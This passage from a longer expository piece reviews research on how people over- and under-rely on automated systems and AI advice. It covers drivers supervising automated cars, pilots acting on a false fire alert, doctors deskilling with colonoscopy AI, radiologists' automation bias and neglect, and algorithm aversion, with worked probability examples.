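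Multiplying the miss rates of a machine and an unaided person can overstate how well they perform together. If the machine misses 5% of weapons and the person misses 30%, multiplying gives 1.5 weapons in 100 getting through. But the 30% comes from a person who finds a weapon fairly often. If the same person misses 80% of weapons when they are this rare (an invented figure), 4 in 100 get through. That is still far fewer than the 30 the person would miss alone, but the person catches only 1 of the 5 weapons the machine misses, rather than the expected 3.5.

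With a worse machine, the combination can do more harm than good. If the machine flags only 60 of the 100 weapons and the person still misses 80% of the other 40, 32 get through. This depends on whether people look harder when their machine is worse. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that they may not if the machine is equally bad all the time.

### Watching the danger and not acting

A test-track study with researchers from Volvo Cars suggests that people can make omission errors even when they keep their eyes on what the machine is doing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and Tivesten, 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automated driving. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed an object in the road, either a car or a bag. The automation did not respond to it, so the driver had to.

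The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, along with reminders to pay attention. Even so, 21 of 76 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that attention partly means understanding that one has to act, and that having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel does not guarantee this understanding. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, also studied 76 drivers on a test track and found that requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

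The drivers may have been waiting for the car to brake, and even a short wait can cause a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, which leaves the driver 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, to start braking. If the driver needs one second to recognise the obstacle and press the pedal, that leaves 0.75 seconds to spare. A driver who first waits one second to see whether the car will brake by itself will hit the obstacle unless there is room to swerve.

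In the Volvo study, drivers had to work out for themselves that the car would not act. In related test-track experiments, a more automated system asked drivers to take over shortly before a similar event. All took control and none crashed. The comparison isn't exact, because these drivers were not supervising the car beforehand, but it suggests that people can respond well to a clear request even after a period of doing nothing.

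The 28% comes from a test track and is not an estimate for ordinary roads. A track is safer than a motorway, drivers may trust researchers not to put them in real danger, and some people might reasonably choose to drive over a bag. The study's strength is that it rules out the usual explanation for these 21 crashes, since the drivers were looking at the object. Some of the trouble also seems to begin before the emergency. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed recordings of the whole drive from 54 of the participants and identified three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing.

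### How people learn to trust a machine

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See explain how people revise their trust in a machine as they learn about its performance (how well it has worked so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). The Volvo drivers' instructions were mostly about process and purpose, while the half-hour drive was evidence of performance. The smooth drive seems to have influenced about a quarter of the drivers more than the instructions did.

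However, half an hour without a failure is weak evidence of reliability. If a car failed at random once an hour on average, it would still have a 61% chance of a perfect half hour. A machine that fails in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure. A clean record of 100 cases is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, but 100 cases are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%, a hundredfold difference that matters when a wrong decision could kill someone.

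The record also has to include cases like the current one. A driver learns little about how a system handles a stationary object from a thousand kilometres behind other cars on a clear road. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how closely differences in trust follow differences in a machine's capability. A driver whose trust has poor resolution trusts the car as much at roadworks, where it may be much less capable, as on an empty motorway.

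People also don't learn from failures they don't notice. Suppose a machine fails in 10 of 1,000 cases and its user checks 100 cases at random. On average, the user will discover one failure. If they remember this as "one failure in a thousand", they will think the machine fails a tenth as often as it does. They should have compared the one failure with the 100 cases they checked. This mistake can sustain itself, because the user then sees less reason to check and discovers even fewer failures.

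Someone who distrusts a machine may stop using it and so get no further evidence that it works. Lee and See point out that low trust can persist for this reason.

The first failure people notice can change their trust in a machine abruptly. In an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray (1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, and their trust in the automatic controls fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. How far trust ought to fall depends on the kind of fault. One simple rule, Laplace's, estimates the chance of failure as the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. After 98 cases without a failure, the estimate is 1%, and a failure in the next case raises it to about 2%.

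By that calculation, one failure should double a person's estimate of the risk, but they should still consider the machine 98% reliable. However, the rule assumes that failures occur at random. A broken sensor will probably keep giving wrong readings until someone repairs it, so a pilot who discovers one should stop trusting it at once. After a first failure, finding out what went wrong is therefore more useful than recalculating the average.

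People are least prepared for a machine's first failure. The Volvo drivers met a single failure after a perfect drive, and Wickens and colleagues' participants met theirs after several perfect diagnoses. These experiments are good tests of how people respond when a trusted machine first goes wrong, but people may respond better the second time. They don't always improve, though. Skitka's students went through twelve failures of the aid, but many of them may never have realised that it had failed, in which case they had nothing to learn from.

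### Bainbridge's argument about taking over

A person who notices a failure may then have to do the job themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why automation can make that harder. Operators have to watch the machine and also handle the hardest cases, because designers automate only the tasks they know how to automate.

Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor an automated system. She took Mackworth's work to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Designers may also have chosen a computer because it can make better decisions than a person, using more information and less time. The operator then cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results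 look acceptable.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An operator who has been controlling a plant by hand also knows what it has been doing for the past hour, which someone who steps in suddenly does not. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned their jobs by hand before automation arrived, and their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might need the most spending on training.

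Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, examined which skills fade with disuse by testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft quite well, even when they reported little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

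This supports Bainbridge on the part of the job that matters most for omission errors, because skill at flying by hand doesn't help a pilot who still believes a faulty instrument.

### Skill loss among doctors who use AI

Colonoscopy offers a more recent test. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

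*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the system was on or off, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

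The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

It is unclear whether AI caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. These extra patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression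 to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In the study, the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3% (186 of 734). This was higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before the doctors had AI, although the latter difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors became less thorough and the AI made up for only about half of the loss. Or perhaps patients in the later period had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rate both with and without AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who had no access to AI during the same months, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

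It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades, and they still performed colonoscopies without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor used to looking less thoroughly may keep doing so when the system is off. This would be complacency, and it might disappear quickly once the doctor noticed it. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to test this.

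The size of the medical harm is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these growths are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

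| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps more often at the end than at the start, and three found them less often.

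This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but a smaller one remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp, which would lower the chance of finding one from 28.3% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and one performed only 14. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning. On average, nearly two years passed between their first colonoscopy in the trial and those of the last phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss.

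Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI encourages doctors to look less carefully, the habit may last only while they are still using it, in which case both results could be correct. An outage on an ordinary working day, when doctors are used to the system's help, would then be a greater risk to a hospital than removing the system permanently.

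There is little other evidence. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not decline, though that study too may not have separated the effects of AI from those of growing experience. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. It calls that result an early signal and lists other possible explanations, including seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients.

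None of this tests Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, because even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Doctors who train with AI from the first day may never learn to search the bowel unaided. Researchers could not compare their performance before and after AI, because they would never have worked without it.

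## Following a machine that is wrong

A false warning calls for a definite action, whereas a missed fire gives the pilot nothing to react to. Suppose three pilots each see a fire light for a healthy engine and shut the engine down. The first doesn't look at the temperature gauge. The second sees a normal reading but decides that the gauge must be slow to respond. The third accepts the reading as evidence against a fire but gives the warning too much weight. All three make the same commission error, but a reminder to look at the gauge could help only the first.

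### Pilots and a false fire alert

In the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting display falsely indicated an engine fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to justify a shutdown.

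The pilots could have checked the alert against the other five indicators. If each indicator misses one real fire in ten, independently of the others, all five would stay silent in only one real fire in 100,000, so finding them all silent would be very strong evidence against a fire. The check takes seconds, so it is worth making even though a needless shutdown usually does less harm than a fire left burning, which might justify acting on a doubtful alert. The pilots' own answers suggest they knew the check was worth making.

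Aviation Today suggested that self-doubt may explain such errors better than faith in the computer. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind and that the computer has information he lacks. That assumption is often correct, which makes it hard to give up on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who knows what normally accompanies an engine fire may fill in the missing details when explaining the decision. These false memories may have formed afterwards, so they do not prove that the pilots misperceived anything at the time. But they make a pilot's own account weak evidence of what the pilot checked, which is a problem for accident investigators.

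The experimenters also varied how accountable they held pilots for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only by searching the results afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

Skitka tested whether people who follow a wrong instruction miss the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. She gave students written scenarios that included all the evidence. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine plane. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability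 of the computer and the gauges from 50% to 90%.

On average, the students did not prefer the computer. When one source was more reliable, most of them followed it. Skitka concluded that students in her simulated flights, who had to look at the gauges for themselves, made commission errors because they failed to look.

But the scenarios made the contrary evidence unusually easy to use, because the students had exact reliability figures, two unambiguous readings and no other task. The average also obscures differences between the students, whose scores formed two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and one towards the gauges. And some experts do abandon a good answer they have already formed, as the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment did.

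Evidence is often ambiguous, so a machine's output can change how people interpret it. A radiologist reading an image without help might think a faint shadow is overlapping tissue. If a system has already marked the area as suspicious, the radiologist may start from that answer, look for a feature that fits a tumour and stop once they find one. This form of anchoring is harder to correct than the kind in which people adjust too little from a starting number. The radiologist may weigh the machine's output and their own impression properly and still be wrong, because their impression already partly reflects that output. People may also skip the comparison and adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

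Some commission errors may come from a preference for acting. In another of Skitka's scenarios, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant. When the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and the gauges were normal, they sided with the computer in 68% of their choices. When the gauges pointed to overheating and the computer found no fault, they sided with the computer in only 31%. In both cases, they usually favoured the source that indicated a shutdown. Following a false fire alert also means acting when the other instruments show no need to, so it may reflect this preference as well as deference to the machine.

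Skitka treated this preference for action as a bias because students sometimes followed the less reliable source. But the right decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would cause. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time, the gauges are right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the chance of overheating was 50% before either reported. If the computer reports overheating and the gauges do not, the chance of overheating is 31%, which is ample reason to shut down a reactor that might otherwise release radioactivity. When Skitka told students that overheating posed no health hazard, the preference for action was weaker but did not disappear. The preference is harder to defend in that case, because waiting carries little risk and a shutdown cuts power to thousands of homes.

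### Measuring how far advice moves people

For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice from a person's answers before and after seeing the machine's:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a machine's estimate of 70%, and settles on 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 0.67. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the machine, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure. The measure is undefined if the person and the machine agree from the start, and it gives odd values if they nearly agree, such as a weight of 2 for someone who moves from 69% to 71% after advice of 70%.

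Whether 0.67 is too high depends on how accurate the pathologist and the machine are. If their errors are independent and typically the same size, and neither's estimates tend to be too high or too low, the best final answer is halfway between the two estimates, which gives the machine's a weight of 0.5. If the pathologist's errors are typically twice as large as the machine's, the best weight is 0.8, and a pathologist at 0.67 is relying on the machine too little. A group's average weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone chose the midpoint, or that half copied the machine's estimate and half kept their own.

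For yes-or-no questions, the counterpart is the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer. A radiographer who disagrees with the machine on 20 X-rays and switches on 12 has a switching rate of 60%. Suppose the radiographer switched on 9 of the 12 X-rays the machine got right and 3 of the 8 it got wrong. The rate is then 75% for good advice and 38% for bad advice, which is much more informative than the overall figure.

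*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) uses "decision switching" to mean any change to an initial interpretation, whether it follows new information or another look at the same information. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three X-ray examinations. They first answered unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI system, and later saw its diagnosis. The system was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used. Its feedback improved participants' accuracy, except when the system was wrong or, for students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality.

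Some people would change their answers on a second look even without advice. If 5% of answers change that way, researchers who don't include a second unaided look will wrongly attribute those changes to the machine. Asking for a first answer may also affect the result, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. But if people see the machine's answer first, there is no initial answer to compare with their final one, so neither measure can detect anchoring.

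Both measures also miss partial acceptance. In work by Sivaraman and colleagues, intensive-care clinicians often followed some parts of an AI system's treatment advice and rejected others, or delayed acting on it (cited in Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*).

### Doctors given wrong advice

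Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the AI and made its suggestions wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases.

The last column of the table shows each group's estimated score on those 40 cases, calculated by applying the group's two accuracy rates to 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

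| Reader | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Estimated score on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Someone who copies every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy fell sharply in both groups, and the results are often cited as evidence of automation bias. But by this estimate, the least experienced radiologists would have scored higher if they had copied every suggestion, because they lost more by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. Also, BI-RADS has several categories, so a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category, which means that not every error in the third column came from following the machine.

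The radiologists also had some reason to trust the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gives an estimated accuracy of 92% under Laplace's rule. A radiologist who would have been right 80% of the time working alone could reasonably defer to such a system until its mistakes became apparent.

Accuracy scores do not show whether the radiologists looked for contrary evidence. Dratsch said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that the team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests that people search less when a machine reassures them. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They were also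 less likely to look at the cancer, and looked at it for less time. This fits Skitka's explanation, although a brief look could also mean that a reader noticed the cancer and quickly dismissed it.

Advice from a language model can be harder to resist than a category or a mark on an image, because it may come with a plausible argument. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which deliberately flawed advice from a language model misled physicians, even though they had trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) also cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias while using a state-of-the-art language model.

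The result is plausible because a doctor who has learned that language models make mistakes still has to know enough about the patient's condition to tell which answer is wrong. How much harm such advice does is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion* concludes that the evidence of impairment from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

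### Reported trust and actual behaviour

Choudhury and colleagues recorded whether people accepted or rejected each piece of advice and how much they trusted it. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians, whose qualifications were self-reported, through a paid online panel. Each participant evaluated 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. After each decision and trust rating, participants learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost points.

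Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. These figures count 50 unanswered cases as rejections. Yet participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors.

The averages could arise without anyone accepting advice they distrusted. Suppose a wrong recommendation fools half the participants, who rate their trust in it at 5 and accept it, while the other half are suspicious, rate it 3.5 and reject it. Average trust is then 4.25, which is 0.75 points lower than for a correct recommendation that everyone believes and rates 5. Half the participants have accepted bad advice, but only those who trusted it. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting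 them.

Staff may still follow bad advice even if they trust it less on average, which is another reason for hospitals not to monitor an AI system through staff surveys alone. The pilots' questionnaire is better evidence that what a person says can differ from what they do, because pilots who acted on the fire message also said that such a message was not enough.

Feedback did not obviously stop participants from following wrong recommendations. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, which is lower than the average for the whole session. The cases differed in difficulty, so this does not show that people got worse. But anyone keeping count would have learned that the system was wrong slightly more often than it was right, and that it was best to reject a recommendation they could not assess.

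Even so, participants made the correct choice in 66% of cases. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct in 48% of cases and rejecting every one in 52%, so participants had some ability to tell good recommendations from bad. No one diagnosed the cases unaided, so it is unclear how well participants would have done alone. A nurse who had no idea what was wrong with a patient was not ignoring a better diagnosis of her own when she accepted a plausible one.

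### What an experiment needs to show bias

To separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice, an experiment needs a group that works without the machine, or comparable cases that the same people judge unaided. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. An experiment that tests them only with advice will find a gap of 40 points, of which 30 are harm from wrong advice and 10 are benefit from correct advice. The 37-point gap for the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment also combines harm and benefit, in unknown proportions.

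The unaided cases also have to be as hard as the aided ones. Real systems often fail on images that people find difficult too, so people would do badly on many of them even without advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which cases receive wrong advice, but these assigned mistakes may be easier to spot than a real system's.

Realistic error rates matter because the error rate determines whether a system's advice does more harm than good. With the figures above, a system that is wrong 5% of the time raises the doctors' overall accuracy from 80% to 88%. A system that is wrong 30% of the time, as in Dratsch's last 40 cases, lowers it to 78%, even though the doctors respond to bad advice in the same way in both cases. Researchers use high error rates because a system that was wrong once in 200 cases would give each participant hardly any chances to err. The results can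 indicate what happens when advice is wrong, but they do not predict how doctors will perform in a clinic.

Large trials of working systems can provide that forecast. *Augmentation or erosion* describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In the completed trial, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. Some radiologists may well have made errors by following the system, but not often enough to cancel its benefits for detection.

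An unrealistic error rate may also change how people behave. Participants who expect a modern medical system to be accurate may defer to one that researchers have secretly made inaccurate, and so seem more gullible than they are. If participants receive feedback, frequent errors may instead make them more suspicious than they would be at work, where failures are rare.

Even in a study with a good control group and a realistic machine, bias is not the only reason people might do worse with the machine than without it on the cases it gets wrong. Reasonable deference to a more accurate system has the same effect. To show bias, researchers must also establish what participants knew about the system's accuracy and what evidence in the case should have changed their minds. Skitka's simulated flights came closer to this than most studies, because they included an unaided comparison group and the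 students knew that the gauges were always right.

Researchers can also detect anchoring by varying the order of the evidence. If people weigh the same evidence properly, it should not matter whether they see the machine's answer before or after studying the case. Researchers can assign the order at random and check whether people who see the machine's answer first end up closer to it. If they do, at least one group is weighing something wrongly. It could be either group, since people who study the case first may cling to their own opinion. To find out which, researchers also need to compare the accuracy of the two groups' final answers.

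### How far expertise protects

Less experienced people usually follow wrong advice more often. In Dratsch's experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each judged four real cases of children who might be autistic, two with an AI tool and two without. The tool underlined relevant behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis. Overall, the clinicians were right 57% of the time with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the tool was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time, while trainees were never right.

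These percentages are based on ten decisions. The counts are four out of six for the trained clinicians and none out of four for the trainees, so a single different answer would change either percentage considerably. The trained clinicians were also right slightly less often when the tool was correct (56%) than when it was wrong, which suggests that the difficulty of the cases affected the results. Clinicians were highly confident whether the tool was right or wrong, so they had little internal warning of its errors. This finding does not depend on those ten decisions alone.

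Choudhury and colleagues found that participants with more than ten years' experience, and those with more self-confidence, distinguished more sharply between correct and wrong recommendations in their trust ratings. The distinction was weaker in cases that participants found difficult. The researchers regard these results as exploratory, and trust was a poor guide to whether participants accepted a recommendation.

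The main counterexample is the professional pilots, virtually all of whom followed the false fire alert. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, offers a reason why experience may help less in a modern cockpit. She distinguishes judgements that aim at correspondence, meaning accuracy about the outside world, from those that aim at coherence, meaning consistency among pieces of information. A pilot landing by eye can use practised intuition to judge height and speed. Electronic displays require the pilot to check whether the data agree, and intuition does not work for this. Thousands of hours of flying may therefore do little to prepare a pilot to notice that one message conflicts with five other indicators.

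Expertise seems to help more in radiology than in aviation, perhaps because an experienced radiologist can often see evidence that the machine is wrong in the same image it assessed, whereas a pilot has to look for that evidence on another instrument. If so, expertise protects people mainly when their skill applies directly to the evidence in front of them. However, no study has compared the two professions on equal terms, and a fire alert also puts pressure on people to act that a mammogram does not.

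Personality seems to matter less. In Skitka's scenario studies, students who favoured the computer tended to be more closed-minded in one study, less tolerant of ambiguity in another and fonder of order in the third. One questionnaire, on the desire for definite answers, measures all three traits, which makes the pattern plausible. But each trait accounted for only about 7% of the variation between students, and Skitka tested many traits in each study, so some links may be due to chance.

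Experts who follow wrong advice less often than novices are not necessarily less biased, because they also have less reason to defer. Suppose a machine is right 70% of the time, a novice 60% and an expert 85%, and their errors are independent. With no other information about a case, the novice should follow the machine in every disagreement and the expert in none. If the novice follows it in 80% of disagreements and the expert in 50%, the expert relies on it far too much despite following it less often than the novice, who relies on it too little.

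## Giving a machine too little weight

Suppose a chafed wire has set off a pilot's fire warning three times in a month. When the warning sounds again, the pilot blames the wire, finishes a radio call and only then looks at the gauge. This time the fire is real, and the engine has been burning for a minute. The pilot gave the warning too little weight, and training that emphasizes false warnings could make this mistake more common.

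### Preferring one's own answer

People discount advice from other people as well as from machines. In experiments on numerical estimates, they typically move only about 30% of the way towards another person's figure. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger described it in 2000 and suggested that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

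Moving only 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate does little harm if the adviser is no more accurate than the person. If the person's expected squared error is 100 and the two err independently, moving 30% of the way towards an equally accurate adviser cuts it to 58, and moving halfway, the best choice, would cut it to 50. But if the adviser is a machine whose errors are typically half as large, moving 30% of the way leaves an error of 51, while copying the machine would leave 25. People who treat a much better machine as they would treat a colleague therefore end up with about twice the squared error they would have had by copying it.

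Küper and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI system's advice, and found that they strongly discounted it. When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the system was right, they switched to the right answer only about 10% of the time. When a dermatologist was right at first and the system was wrong, they kept the right answer about 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the system entirely would score 100% on this second measure, so a high score doesn't by itself show good judgement. Overall, the advice improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

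### Radiologists with a more accurate machine

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 227 professional radiologists could make good use of a system that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

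The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source, using a version of the odds formula that Rastogi and colleagues used. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect". Suppose the AI's prediction favours a condition by 9 to 1, and the radiologist's own assessment is 4 to 1 against. If the two are independent, the correct probability that the condition is present is 69%. At the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at 34%.

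Ignorance of the system's quality does not obviously explain why the radiologists gave it too little weight. Before starting, they saw figures on its performance and 50 example cases, and only 16% later described it as inaccurate. Offering some of them money for accuracy made no significant difference.

Underweighting also cannot explain why the predictions made some assessments worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to correlation neglect, meaning that radiologists treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray.

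For example, suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30% because of the same shadow. Together, the two figures suggest a chance between 30% and 40%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will think it supports the diagnosis, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. Even if the radiologist gives the prediction too little weight, say 0.26, and their own view full weight, they will raise their estimate from 40% to 49% when it should fall.

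The experiment produced the same pattern. The AI's help made the radiologists less accurate when it gave a middling probability and more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent. These effects roughly cancelled out on average, but individual radiologists differed, and 48% did better with the AI than without it.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI system more weight when they believe it is more accurate, so at least some of the neglect may come from underestimating the machine's accuracy.

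Reluctance to rely on a good system may fade as people gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used hospital records to study a system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

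The radiologists may have learned that the system was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Agreement rates alone cannot show which happened, and follow-up scans help only a little. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the system did not find, the radiologist and the system both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

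### After a visible mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants could earn money by accurately forecasting outcomes such as how well business students would do. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Seeing the person make mistakes did not discourage them from choosing the person in the same way.

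These participants judged the model against perfection when they should have compared it with the alternative. A model that is off by 10 points on average will be visibly wrong almost every time, but it is still a better choice than a person who is off by 15.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters in national security discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

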